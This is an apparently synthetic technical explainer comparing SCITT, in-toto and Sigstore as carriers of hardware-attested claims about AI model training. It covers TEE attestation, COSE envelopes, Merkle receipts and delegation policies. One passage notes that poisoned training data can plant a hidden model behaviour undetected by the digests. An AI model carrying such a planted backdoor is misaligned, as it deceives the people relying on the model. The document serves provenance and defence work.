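# SCITT signed statements compared with in-toto and Sigstore for carrying hardware-backed claims about AI model training

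## What a hardware-backed claim about training has to carry

SCITT and Sigstore are systems for publishing signed claims about digital artifacts, such as software packages, so that others can later check who claimed what. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is an architecture published in June 2026 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Sigstore is an open-source signing system that people often use to sign in-toto statements, small JSON documents that describe an artifact or how someone made it. A trained AI model is also an artifact, a large file of numbers, and either system could carry a claim about where the model came from.

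A claim about how a model was trained usually rests on the developer's word. Some processors can sign a report of the code they started, using a key that the developer does not control. If a developer trains a model on such a processor, the developer could not have made up the report alone. But the report is only binary data about a machine, and it does not name a model. Someone has to tie it to a particular model file, sign the combination, and put the result where nobody can replace it unnoticed. SCITT is one way to do that, and in-toto with Sigstore is another.

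### How hardware measures code and signs for it

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the host operator cannot read or alter. Training calls for the whole machine, a "confidential virtual machine". Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have had a matching mode since the Hopper generation, which protects data on its way between processor and GPU. All this costs some speed. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same server with the protection on and off, and training on eight GPUs came out about 10 to 13% slower with it on. (They work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and took the security of the hardware as given.)

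"Measuring" code means hashing it. A hash function turns any file, whatever its size, into a short digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest. A digest therefore works as a name for one exact sequence of bytes. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, gives AMD's rule for a virtual machine in slightly simplified form. The processor keeps a running value LD, the launch digest, and updates it for every page of memory that goes into the new machine:

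LD ← Hash(LD ‖ page ‖ metadata)

The bars stand for joining the pieces end to end. Each value feeds into the next, so the final digest depends on every page and the order of the pages. A host that includes one altered page gets a different digest and cannot correct it afterwards.

The processor then signs a report that contains the digest. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly that message. On AMD chips, the signing key is derived from a secret unique to the chip and from its firmware versions, and AMD certifies the key. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* describes an extra step for TDX. The virtual machine requests a report from the hardware, and a separate protected program on the same host confirms that the report came from that host and signs it. A chain of certificates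 links the signed report, called a "quote", to Intel.

Training claims rely mainly on one small field in the report. In AMD's report, software inside the virtual machine chooses the field's 64 bytes, and the firmware copies them in without interpreting them. In the usual method, which Powell describes, the virtual machine generates a key pair, hashes the public key, and puts the hash in that field. A reader of the report then knows that a machine that started with this exact code requested the hardware's signature for this key. The virtual machine can then sign ordinary documents with its own key. Intel's quotes have an equivalent field.

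A launch digest covers only what was in memory at launch, so it misses a training script that the machine downloads ten minutes later. TDX therefore has separate registers. The IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft format for TDX claims, lists one for the machine's initial contents (MRTD) and others (RTMRs) that software can extend as it loads more. Each layer can measure the next before starting it, from firmware to bootloader to kernel to application. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the IETF's general model of remote attestation, calls this layered attestation. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a research system that extends this with a kernel module that measures machine-learning programs at run time.

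NVIDIA's GPU attestation report does not cover the training script. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs how NVIDIA's scheme works, describes a report with 64 measurement records for components such as firmware and configuration, plus data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The hardware evidence therefore applies to the training code only if the virtual machine's own measurements cover that code, either directly or through a program that they cover.

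### Evidence, attestation results and the word "attestation"

Few people who download a model could interpret a raw hardware report. Doing so requires the manufacturer's certificates, a list of firmware versions without known vulnerabilities, and the digests that the approved code should produce. The RATS architecture assigns this work to a *verifier*. The device produces *evidence*, the signed hardware report. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values (the known-good digests) and with endorsements, in which a manufacturer vouches for the device, and then issues an *attestation result*, a signed judgement on the evidence. The *relying party*, whoever uses the model or acts on the claim, reads the result.

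The device signs the evidence, and the verifier signs the attestation result. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a relying party that accepts results needs to trust only the verifier and can ignore differences between vendors' formats. But it inherits the verifier's mistakes. To avoid those, it needs the evidence itself and the means to appraise it.

In RATS, a server full of GPUs is a composite device, meaning that each part produces evidence and a lead part gathers it. A confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs comes with a quote that chains to Intel, along with GPU reports that chain to NVIDIA, each with its own certificates and lists of approved values. The virtual machine can also appraise the GPUs itself, but then the outside verifier must trust the measured code that did the appraising.

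A training claim also needs evidence of when it was made. In a live exchange, the verifier sends a random number, called a nonce, and the device signs it together with the evidence, so an old report cannot be replayed. Someone who downloads a model a year after training cannot do this because the virtual machine is gone. RATS describes signed timestamps as an alternative but notes that for many TEEs the only clock is outside the TEE and controlled by the host. A published training claim therefore needs either a verifier that checked a nonce at the time or an outside record of when the claim appeared, which a log can supply.

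The word "attestation" can mislead newcomers. The SCITT standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), quotes two official definitions. The US standards agency NIST defines attestation as a procedure in which someone signs measurements that hardware has stored and the requester validates them. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines it, without mentioning hardware, as a statement that somebody has shown certain requirements to be met. Confidential-computing engineers use the word in NIST's sense, while in-toto users call any signed in-toto statement an attestation, even if it was produced on an ordinary laptop. A "training attestation" could therefore be a processor's report or a developer's signed assertion, and only the processor's report is hardware-backed.

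### A fine-tuning run in a confidential virtual machine

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an existing model by training it further on new data. The training runs in a TDX virtual machine with eight NVIDIA GPUs, on one server of the kind that Asad and Grunseid tested.

1. The host starts the virtual machine and the hardware measures its initial image.
2. Software in the image checks the GPUs' reports and generates a key pair. The private key never leaves the TEE.
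3. The software puts the hash of the public key in the free field of the report and obtains a quote.
4. It hashes the training code, the configuration, the base model and the dataset manifest, which is a list of the data files with their digests.
5. Training runs and produces a checkpoint, the file that holds the new model's weights. The software hashes that too.
6. It writes a claim that lists the five digests, signs the claim with its key, and releases it along with the hardware evidence.

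The hardware signs evidence about a key, and only that key signs the claim. The digests in the claim are true only if the software in the image computed them correctly. If the image lets an administrator log in and use the key, the administrator can sign any five digests, and the hardware evidence will look the same.

Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues describe this design for compiling software in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*: the TEE makes a short-lived key, obtains a report that binds the key, does the build, signs a claim about the resulting binary and registers the claim in a log. They ran it on projects including OpenSSL. The closest precedent for models is *Atlas*, by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), who fine-tuned two language models with a TDX-based prototype. Atlas hashes each step's inputs and outputs, signs the record with a key that the TEE generated, and stores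 it in an extended version of Rekor, Sigstore's log. Spoczynski and colleagues report that this slowed training by less than 8% in preliminary tests. They also name GPU attestation as an unsolved integration problem, so the eight-GPU run goes beyond what they built.

### Statement, envelope, log and check

Four layers lie between the TEE and a reader, and it helps to consider them separately because a choice at one layer does not determine the choices at the others.

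The statement contains the five digests and the part each file played. The envelope holds the statement together with its signature and metadata such as the signer's name. SCITT's envelope is COSE, a compact binary format, while in-toto statements usually travel in DSSE, a simple JSON one. However, the SCITT standard lists in-toto among the formats that its envelope can hold. The log records signed statements so that nobody can change or remove them unnoticed. Before acting on the claim, a careful relying party verifies the signature, appraises the evidence or an attestation result, checks the proof from the log, and hashes the downloaded checkpoint to see whether it is the file in the claim.

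A log is useful even when a claim is signed, because a signature shows who signed but does not stop the signer from showing one claim to a regulator and another to customers, or from destroying an embarrassing claim later. An append-only log lets its operator add entries, but makes any change, deletion or reordering detectable. It is usually built as a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process on the results until only one digest, the root, remains. The operator signs the root, which changes if any entry is altered.

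An inclusion proof shows that one entry is under a given root without revealing the rest of the log. The SCITT standard has a small example: a log of eight entries and a proof for entry 7, counting from zero. Write H for the hash function and h7 for the digest of the claim. The proof supplies three further digests: h6 for the neighbouring entry, h45 for the pair before that, and h0123 for the first half of the log. The reader computes

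a = H(h6 ‖ h7)

b = H(h45 ‖ a)

root = H(h0123 ‖ b)

and compares the last value with the root that the operator signed. Doubling the log adds only one digest to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20. The proof can travel with the claim, and the reader can check it offline. (SCITT's name for a signed proof of this kind is a receipt.)

A dishonest operator has one remaining attack, equivocation, in which it keeps two versions of the log and shows different roots to different people, each with inclusion proofs that work. A reader with a single proof cannot detect this. Readers or auditors have to exchange and compare the signed roots they hold, or demand a consistency proof, which shows that a later version of the log extends an earlier one. When two signed roots conflict, the operator's signatures prove misconduct, as Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues note.

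### What a perfect claim leaves unproved

If every check passes, the reader knows that a genuine TEE started with known code, and that this code recorded certain inputs and recorded this checkpoint as the output. This is much more than a developer's word, but it gives the reader very little information about whether the model is any good.

A digest of the dataset manifest identifies which files went into training but doesn't show what they contain. If someone planted examples before the run that teach the model a hidden behaviour, every digest still matches. Spoczynski and colleagues count this kind of poisoning among the threats to Atlas. Their remedy is to produce records for earlier stages too, including data preparation, and chain them together. That helps against tampering between stages, but not against data that was already bad when the first record began.

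Code has the same weakness. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation cannot detect vulnerabilities or backdoors in the software it measures. Attestation produces the same quality of evidence for a training script with a bug in its loss function as for a sound one. The script's digest is useful to someone who can read the script or who trusts someone who has read it.

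Logging does not make a claim true either. Birkholz and colleagues state in the SCITT standard that registration proves that an issuer produced the statement, and that issuers can make false statements. Issuers can also withhold statements. A developer might fine-tune a model twenty times and publish only the record that looks cleanest. The checkpoint digest is useful only to someone who has the checkpoint file, so a customer who uses a model through a company's web service cannot tell from the claim which model is answering.

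All of this assumes that the hardware is secure. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. An attacker who breaks the processor platform can issue reports with any contents, including, at worst, reports for code that never ran. An attacker who breaks only the software inside one TEE can sign false claims with that TEE's key, but the report still shows the true launch measurement, so an investigator can trace the fault to the code. They expect software failures to be more common, which seems right given how much software a training image contains.

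Physical access is the harder problem for training claims. Intel states in its TDX white paper that TDX does not defend against an attacker who replays old memory contents by physical means. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, concludes that customers have to trust the cloud provider to guard the machines. Relying on the provider is often tolerable when the server is rented, since the cloud company has no stake in the claim. But a lab that trains in its own data center has physical access to the hardware and is also the party making the claim.

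On a single H100 GPU, Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU's control processor but leaves most of the surrounding metadata readable in shared memory. They write that a hostile host could change pointers there and so reorder, repeat or drop commands. They rate this as a possible partial loss of execution integrity and reported it to NVIDIA. It may be a minor leak for a customer who wants only privacy, but it matters more for a training claim, which depends on the GPU having carried out the right commands in the right order.

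## How SCITT signs, registers and proves a statement

SCITT standardises the envelope around a claim and the procedure for logging it, but leaves the claim's content to whoever makes it. An *issuer* puts a statement in a signed envelope. A *transparency service*, which operates the log, checks the envelope, adds it to the log and returns a receipt. The issuer, or anyone else who holds the envelope, then attaches the receipt and passes both on.

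Engineers from MITRE, Microsoft and Fraunhofer SIT presented the idea behind SCITT at an IETF session on 28 July 2022. Their slides, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT)* (IETF, 2022), start from the premise that nobody can stop a supplier from making false claims, but that suppliers become accountable if customers accept only claims from a tamper-evident register. (At the time, the service was called an "e-notary" and a signed statement a "claim".) The IETF chartered a working group on 12 October 2022, according to its *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust* (2022). The IETF's steering group approved the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues three years later, and the standard came out in June 2026 as RFC 9943. A companion, RFC 9942, came out the same month as *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), and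 defines the format of the receipts. The use cases in RFC 9943 all concern software, so a trained model is a new kind of artifact for the standard, but its format works for any artifact.

### The envelope and the bytes under the signature

CBOR is a binary relative of JSON, and COSE is the IETF's way to sign and encrypt data in it. The IETF's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE)* defines several message forms. SCITT statements must use COSE_Sign1, which has a single signer and four parts in a fixed order:

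1. the protected header, a set of labelled values that the signature covers
2. the unprotected header, a set of labelled values that the signature does not cover
3. the payload, which in SCITT is the statement
4. the signature

The signer cannot sign these four parts as they stand, since one of them is the signature. It builds a temporary array, the Sig_structure, and signs the bytes of that:

Sig_structure = ("Signature1", protected header, external data, payload)

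The fixed text at the front identifies the single-signer form. COSE's multi-signer form uses different text, so converting a message from one form to the other invalidates the signature. "External data" holds anything the application signs but does not send, and it defaults to an empty string. The signed structure includes the complete payload, however the parties transport it.

The Sig_structure does not include the unprotected header, so anyone who handles the message can add, change or delete values there without breaking the signature. SCITT depends on this to attach receipts, which exist only after the issuer has signed.

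To verify a statement, a reader rebuilds the Sig_structure from the message and checks the signature with the issuer's public key. COSE leaves the application to check that the key belongs to the right party and that this party is allowed to sign this kind of message. SCITT handles both checks with header values and the service's rules.

### Headers for the signer and the subject

COSE headers use integers as labels, which keeps them short. The ones that matter for SCITT are these:

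| Label | Content | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signature algorithm | Protected header |
| 3 | Content type, the media type of the payload | Protected header |
| 4 | Key identifier | Protected header |
| 15 | CWT Claims, with issuer and subject | Protected header, compulsory |
| 33 | The issuer's certificate and the chain above it | Protected or unprotected header |
| 34 | A hash of the issuer's certificate | Protected header |
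| 394 | Receipts | Unprotected header of a statement |
| 395 | Type of log | Protected header of a receipt |
| 396 | Proofs from the log | Unprotected header of a receipt |

CWT stands for CBOR Web Token, a format for short claims about identity. *CBOR Web Token (CWT) Claims in COSE Headers* (Looker and Jones, 2024) moved such claims into the header so that software can read them even when the payload is encrypted, missing or not CBOR. SCITT needs this so that a transparency service can treat the payload as opaque bytes and still read who issued the statement and what it concerns.

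Label 15 must contain an issuer (claim 1) and a subject (claim 2), which is a string the issuer chooses to identify the artifact. Issuers must agree among themselves on a shared subject before a reader can use it to collect everything that a lab, an auditor and a customer have registered about the same model. The format does not require the subject to contain the artifact's digest, so the payload or a naming rule that the parties add must link the statement to one exact file.

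The protected header can identify the issuer's key with a certificate chain (label 33) or the hash of a certificate (label 34). If it contains neither, it must have a key identifier (label 4). A key identifier is a weak substitute because COSE treats it as a hint and lets several keys share the same one. Birkholz and colleagues leave the method for finding keys out of scope, so a recipient who doesn't already know the issuer needs some other way to look up the key.

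### Payloads too large or too secret to send

COSE lets a sender leave the payload out of the message and deliver it separately. The payload field is then nil, and the payload is called "detached". This keeps the signed message small and lets the content stay where it is already stored. Verifying the signature still requires every byte of the payload, because the Sig_structure includes all of it. A transparency service therefore needs the full payload too, since it must verify the signature before registering a statement.

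If the issuer doesn't want to send the payload to the service, it can sign a hash instead. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Hash Envelope* (Steele, Lasker and Birkholz, 2026) standardised this in July 2026. The digest becomes the payload, and protected labels describe it. Label 258, for the hash algorithm, is compulsory. Labels 259, for the media type of the original content, and 260, for a place to fetch it, are optional. Label 3, for the content type, must be absent because it would describe the digest, and a reader could mistake that for the type of the original. In the standard's example, the payload is the SHA-256 digest of a list of software components, and label 260 gives the web address of the full list.

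The service can now check the signature without seeing the original. To confirm what the issuer signed, a reader needs to get the original, hash it and compare the result with the signed digest. Until then, the reader knows only that the issuer signed a digest of something.

A lab might do this to keep a training claim secret. It could commit to a detailed training record today and show it only to an auditor next year. Size is rarely the reason, since the claim lists digests and the checkpoint is stored elsewhere.

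### Five steps to registration

Birkholz and colleagues set out registration in five steps:

1. The client that submits the statement authenticates itself to the service. The client need not be the issuer, and each service chooses its own method.
2. The service verifies the issuer's signature and checks that the required protected headers are present. It may also inspect the payload.
3. The service applies its registration policy, the rules it has set for what it will record.
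4. The service adds the statement to its log.
5. The service returns a receipt.

Every service must check the signature. If the issuer has a certificate, this includes building the complete chain from that certificate to a root that the service currently lists as a *trust anchor*, a starting point it trusts without further proof. All other checks are optional. A service may admit every authenticated submission if that is its written policy. A reader therefore learns very little from "registered with a SCITT service" without knowing which service and which policy.

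The service may do the last two steps in batches and may send the receipt later, but it must register the statement before it releases the receipt, which contains proof of the registration. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by contrast, a log of website certificates first returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, and somebody has to check afterwards that it did.

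After checking a statement and before logging it, the service must replace the unprotected header with an empty one. It may use values from that header during its checks, such as a certificate chain, but they don't go into the log entry. Attaching a receipt changes the unprotected header, so if the entry included that header, the statement would no longer match its entry. Because the header is logged empty, a reader can always recover the logged bytes by emptying the statement's unprotected header.

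This rule can separate a hardware-backed claim from its evidence. Suppose a developer puts the TEE's evidence in the unprotected header because it is bulky and already has its own signature. The service could check it there and approve the statement, but the logged copy would omit it. Birkholz and colleagues do require services to keep enough material for auditors to repeat the checks, including data needed to authenticate a statement, so the evidence might be kept in a separate store. It's safer to put the evidence in the payload, where the issuer's signature covers it and the log entry commits to it.

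### Policies and trust anchors on the log

SCITT requires a service to register its policy and trust anchors as signed statements in the same log as other statements, and to apply the policy it committed most recently. The service may change its policy and trust anchors at any time, but the log records every change. This is meant to prevent a service from quietly changing its rules to admit a bad statement and then restoring the old ones.

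An auditor can then replay the log from the beginning, find the policy that was in force when each statement was registered, and repeat the checks. If a statement could not have passed them, the service has broken its own rules, and the log is the evidence. Auditing several services this way takes more work because Birkholz and colleagues let each operator choose how to encode its policies, which could be as a small program or a page of prose.

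No earlier policy exists to admit the first one, so a service must support at least one of three ways to start: using a preconfigured policy with trust anchors, accepting the first statement without checks if it contains a valid policy, or providing a separate authenticated management interface. Birkholz and colleagues prefer methods that rely only on registered statements, because an auditor can follow those without special knowledge of the implementation. They consider a preconfigured policy that nobody can update unsuitable for a long-lived service, because the service may have to fix a mistake in it.

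### From a receipt to a signed root

A receipt is also a COSE_Sign1 message, signed by the service. Its protected header contains the algorithm, the type of log (label 395) and the CWT Claims, in which the service is the issuer. In the SCITT example, the receipt has the same subject as the statement. The value 1 under label 395 stands for the SHA-256 Merkle tree that Certificate Transparency uses, which was the only type in the registry that Steele and colleagues set up. Other logs need their own profile, as Microsoft's ledger does.

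The receipt's unprotected header contains the proofs under label 396. An inclusion proof consists of the size of the log, the position of the entry (the "leaf index") and a list of digests. For the example from the previous section, with size 8 and index 7, the standard prints the three digests in shortened form:

h6 = c561d333…f9850597

h45 = 75f177fd…2e73a8ab

h0123 = 0bdaaed3…32568964

The digests come in the order in which the reader needs them, from the bottom of the tree to the top. The reader takes the logged bytes of the statement, with the unprotected header empty, and computes

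h7 = H(0x00 ‖ statement)

h67 = H(0x01 ‖ h6 ‖ h7)

h4567 = H(0x01 ‖ h45 ‖ h67)

root = H(0x01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h4567)

The leading byte, 0x00 for an entry and 0x01 for a pair of digests, distinguishes the two kinds of input. Without it, someone could pass off two joined digests from inside the tree as an entry that nobody logged.

At each level the digest from the proof goes on the left here, because entry 7 is the last of eight and everything else lies to its left. The order matters, since hashing two digests the other way round gives a different result. In a log of eight, the reader can get the order from the index in binary, starting with the last digit: a 1 puts the digest from the proof on the left and a 0 puts it on the right. Index 7 is 111, so it goes left three times. Index 4 is 100, which gives right, right, left. (The general algorithm has an extra rule for logs whose size is not a power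 of two.)

The reader now has a root but does not yet know whether the service ever signed it. The receipt's own payload is detached, and the missing payload is the root. The reader therefore puts the computed root into the receipt's Sig_structure and checks the service's signature:

("Signature1", receipt's protected header, empty string, root)

If any bit of the statement or the three digests has changed, the computed root will be different and the signature check will fail. Steele and colleagues recommend leaving the root out of the receipt, because badly written software could otherwise verify the signature on the included root without comparing that root with the one computed from the proof.

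The signature covers the root but not the size and index, which are in the unprotected header. Somebody could change the size and index from "8, 7" to "12, 11" and the receipt would still verify, because the proof for the last entry in a log of twelve also needs three digests, all on the left. The receipt therefore proves that the statement is in the log, but not its position there.

The example receipt also has no date, an omission that matters more for training claims. Birkholz and colleagues treat the moment of logging as the registration time, but none of the mandatory receipt fields contains it. Steele and colleagues suggest the standard token claims for issue and expiry times as one way to give a receipt a validity period, but leave the details open. To let someone check offline when a training claim was registered, a service would have to include a signed time in its receipts and commit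 in its policy to what that time means.

Receipts can also carry consistency proofs. Steele and colleagues give an example in which a log grows from 20 entries to 104 and the proof needs six digests. SCITT services must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. If a service doesn't offer them, auditors with access to the entries have to detect a forked log.

### Transparent statements

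Adding a receipt under label 394 in a signed statement's unprotected header makes it a *transparent statement*. The label holds a list, so one statement can hold receipts from several services. A transparent statement is still a signed statement, and anyone can register it again with another service. For example, a lab could register the same training claim with its own service and a regulator's, then attach both receipts to one file.

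A reader must trust the key of at least one service whose receipt is attached. The reader may then check only that receipt and skip the issuer's signature, because the service has already verified it. This is convenient for a package manager that checks thousands of files, but unsuitable for a training claim. The hardware evidence supports the key that signed the claim, so a reader must check the signature to connect the evidence to the claim.

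The published standard leaves the storage and discovery of transparent statements out of scope. When the IETF's steering group reviewed the draft in September 2025, Mohamed Boucadair asked how a reader would get the latest statement about a component instead of a stale one, and what would happen if a service disappeared. (Both questions are in Birkholz and colleagues' document history.) A reader who has the receipt and the service's public key can still check a statement offline after the service has gone.

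### The fine-tuning run as a signed statement

In the fine-tuning run from the previous section, software in a TDX virtual machine generated a key pair, put the hash of the public key in a hardware quote, and finished with five digests to sign. To register the claim, it needs an identity that the service accepts, and the key is only as old as the training run. Suppose the developer, "lab.example", operates a certificate authority and that the service lists its root as a trust anchor. The authority examines the quote and issues a certificate for the key. The signed statement could then look like this:

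```
Protected header
   1   algorithm         ES256
   3   content type      application/json
  15   CWT Claims
         1  issuer       https://lab.example
         2  subject      lab.example/models/tuned-1
  33   certificates      TEE key's certificate, then the lab's

Unprotected header       (empty)

Payload
       training code     SHA-256 digest
       configuration     SHA-256 digest
       base model        SHA-256 digest
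       dataset manifest  SHA-256 digest
       checkpoint        SHA-256 digest
       evidence          TDX quote and eight GPU reports

Signature                made with the TEE's private key
```

SCITT doesn't prescribe a payload layout, so the one here is invented. An in-toto statement could replace this payload if label 3 were changed. The certificates must be ready before the software signs, because they go in the protected header.

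The service builds the certificate chain to the lab's root, verifies the signature, applies its policy and logs the statement. It then returns a receipt, which is stored under label 394. Someone who downloads the model later can recompute the log's root, check the signatures on the statement and the receipt, and hash the checkpoint. These checks establish that lab.example vouched for the key and that the key's holder signed these digests.

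They do not yet establish that a TEE was involved. To establish that, the reader has to hash the public key in the first certificate, compare the result with the free field in the quote, and then appraise the quote and the GPU reports. RFC 9943 does not specify this comparison. Without it, a dishonest lab could run the training anywhere, sign with an ordinary key and paste in a genuine quote from another machine, and the statement would still pass every check that SCITT defines. A usable scheme for training claims therefore needs a written profile on top of SCITT that specifies where the evidence goes and how to check the binding.

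A trust anchor can be the lab's certificate authority or anything else that a COSE header can reference, so a service could also accept a key based on the hardware evidence. The reader would then depend less on the lab and more on the service's ability to appraise quotes.

### Guarantees and disclaimers

Birkholz and colleagues state three security guarantees:

1. Readers can identify and authenticate the statements that issuers make about artifacts.
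2. Readers can audit the provenance and history of statements independently and get consistent answers.
3. Issuers can prove efficiently that a service has logged their statement.

The second guarantee holds only for people who can read the log. According to the 2022 slides, a transparent registry need not be public, and its operator may control access. If a lab keeps its log private, a customer with a receipt for a statement can confirm that the statement is in the log, but has to rely on someone else to audit the rest.

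Birkholz and colleagues also consider dishonest participants. A corrupt issuer or service can do damage, but its signatures are evidence of what it did. Nobody can frame an issuer for a statement it never signed, or a service for an entry it never registered, as long as each keeps control of its own keys.

Erik Kline asked during the review what an issuer or a service should do about a compromised key beyond announcing it. Under the published text, a service that loses control of the key that signs its receipts can roll its log back to a point before the compromise, set up new credentials and issue fresh receipts. That may be the least bad option, but to an outsider, a rollback looks much like the deletion that an append-only log is supposed to expose. Honest issuers who registered after the compromise would also have to register again.

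SCITT does not prevent issuers from lying. An issuer that learns of a problem with its statement should correct it by registering a new one with the same issuer and subject, and other issuers can register statements that contradict it. The log keeps both the false statement and the correction, which helps anyone who wants to know how often a lab has had to revise its claims.

Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to reject any signed statement for which they cannot find a receipt from a service they trust. A customer who follows this advice will reject a claim that an issuer shows them privately but never logged. The advice does not help anyone detect fine-tuning runs that a lab never mentions.

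Statements may appear in the log in a different order from the one in which they were signed. Issuers sign before they submit, so a lab could sign a claim for one checkpoint in January and another in March, then register the March claim first. Unless the service's policy rules this out, a reader cannot infer from the order of two entries which was signed first. At best, registration shows that a claim existed by the time the service logged it. Evidence of when the training happened has to come from elsewhere, such as a verifier that sent the TEE a fresh nonce during the run.

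## The case for SCITT from confidential computing

Antoine Delignat-Lavaud and Cédric Fournet, who co-wrote the SCITT standard, work on confidential computing, the practice of running software in TEEs. In 2023 they and five Microsoft colleagues described a *Code Transparency Service* (CTS), a SCITT transparency service that runs in a TEE and records which code other TEEs run. In their design, a TEE can sign a claim about work it has just done, and the service logs the claim only if the hardware evidence satisfies rules registered beforehand. The best argument for carrying training claims in SCITT is that a TEE could train a model and sign claims about that training in the same way.

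### Why attested code still needs a log

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues start with the example of a chat service that people use to discuss their health. The service runs in a TEE, so a user's software can confirm the digest of the code before sending anything. But the user can't tell from a digest whether the code is trustworthy. In principle, the user could download the source, read it all, compile it and compare digests. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues consider this impossible in practice, because reviewers still find critical flaws in code used for years and cloud services often change weekly.

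They therefore aim to make bad code traceable afterwards rather than catch all of it in advance. The user's software refuses to send data unless the code comes with a receipt from CTS. Suppose a government forces the provider to direct one user's traffic to a special build that copies conversations. The provider can sign that build and the hardware will attest to it correctly, so both checks pass. But to get a receipt, the provider has to put the build in the log, where an auditor may find it with the provider's signature attached. Microsoft similarly argues that a thief who signs malware with a stolen key must either stay out of the log, which is itself suspicious, or leave a permanent record.

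The model for this is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. According to Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, it has grown to more than 10 billion certificates, and some certificate authorities that broke the rules have lost their trusted status. That threat deters misconduct only if somebody reads the log. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect only a few organisations to audit CTS, since audits are expensive, but everyone who relies on the shared log would benefit.

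### Delegation policies

A service might log a binary only if it was built from the stated source code. CTS could check this by compiling the source itself, but everyone who relies on CTS would also have to trust its compilers and build scripts. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues keep CTS small by having it check signatures, receipts and attestation reports, while heavier tasks such as compilation run in other TEEs.

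A *delegation policy* connects the two. It is a signed claim in which a person or organisation states in advance which TEE may do a task and sign for the result on their behalf. It contains the task, the TEE configuration, the rules for judging the hardware evidence, and a template for the claim that the TEE will make. The process then runs as follows:

1. The person or organisation signs the delegation policy and registers it with CTS.
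2. When the task is due, the cloud provider starts a TEE with the registered configuration.
3. The TEE generates a temporary signing key and obtains an attestation report that binds the public key to the TEE's code.
4. The TEE does the task.
5. If the task succeeds, the TEE writes a claim about the result, adds the attestation report and a log of the work, and signs the claim with the temporary key.
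6. The TEE submits the claim to CTS.
7. CTS checks the report and the configuration against the latest delegation policy for that task. If they match, it logs the claim.

After the first step, an untrusted party can run the rest of the process. If the cloud provider starts a different image, the measurement will not match and CTS will reject the claim. The provider can still delay the task or decline to run it.

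In the SCITT example in the previous section, the lab's certificate authority had to inspect the TDX quote and vouch for the TEE's key. With a delegation policy, the service can accept the key based on the evidence and the registered rules. The service also compares the key with the quote, a step that RFC 9943 leaves unspecified. However, RFC 9943 doesn't require services to support delegation policies, so a reader would have to know that a particular service uses them.

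### Replacing the build with a training run

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues used delegation to build software. The version for training below is only an illustration, which applies their steps to the fine-tuning run from the earlier sections. Before the run, lab.example would register something like this:

```
Delegation policy, signed by lab.example
   task             fine-tune the base model on the dataset
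   TEE              TDX image with a stated measurement
   evidence rules   valid TDX quote and eight GPU reports,
                    no firmware with known flaws
   claim template   digests of training code, configuration,
                    base model, dataset manifest, checkpoint
```

The TEE would train the model, fill in the five digests and sign them. The service would log the claim only if the quote and the GPU reports satisfied the policy.

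The closest real project is in India. *DEPA-Training*, by volunteers at the technology group iSPIRT, describes a system in which organisations train models on sensitive data inside attested "clean rooms", under electronic contracts that code enforces. Like a delegation policy, the contracts set the terms before the run. The published scenarios include segmenting brain tumours in MRI scans and predicting credit defaults, with fine-tuning of language models planned. But the description doesn't mention a signed and logged claim about the finished model.

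Registering the policy first would commit the lab to its code and evidence rules before it knew how the model would turn out. If each policy covered a single run, an auditor could also look for policies that never led to a claim and ask what happened to those models. This would make it harder for a lab to fine-tune a model twenty times and publish only the cleanest record. The check would not work if a policy allowed any number of runs, and a lab could still train outside the system altogether.

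The evidence rules could also make it harder for a lab to forge a claim by tampering with hardware in its own building. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from listed processors in known cloud data centers, a restriction that a lab could accept if it rents its machines. But the lab writes the policy, and CTS checks only whether the TEE complied with it, so an approved image with an administrator login would still pass.

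The policy could specify the dataset too. *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*, by Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues, describes how to do this for federated learning, in which several data owners train one model without pooling their data. Each owner builds a Merkle tree over its dataset, and the root goes into the configuration that the hardware measures at launch. The TEE checks every block it reads against that tree, which prevents an owner from swapping data during a run. In the fine-tuning example, by contrast, the reader relies on the training software to hash the manifest correctly. In early tests on a small image dataset, the TEE and the dataset checks together reduced training throughput by about 5%.

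An auditor can't repeat a training run as easily as a software build. With deterministic build tools, anyone can recompile the source and blame the build service if the binary differs. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd et al., 2024) points out that repeating a training run can cost a great deal and may still produce a different model, because training is not fully deterministic. A training claim therefore depends more heavily on the TEE than a build claim does.

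The other is that a training run can last for weeks, and the temporary key sits in the TEE's memory the whole time. Guo, Paverd and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from TEEs through side channels, such as patterns in memory access. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false digests, and the service would accept them because the attestation report is genuine. A simple precaution is to generate the key only when the checkpoint is ready, since the TEE can request a report at any time.

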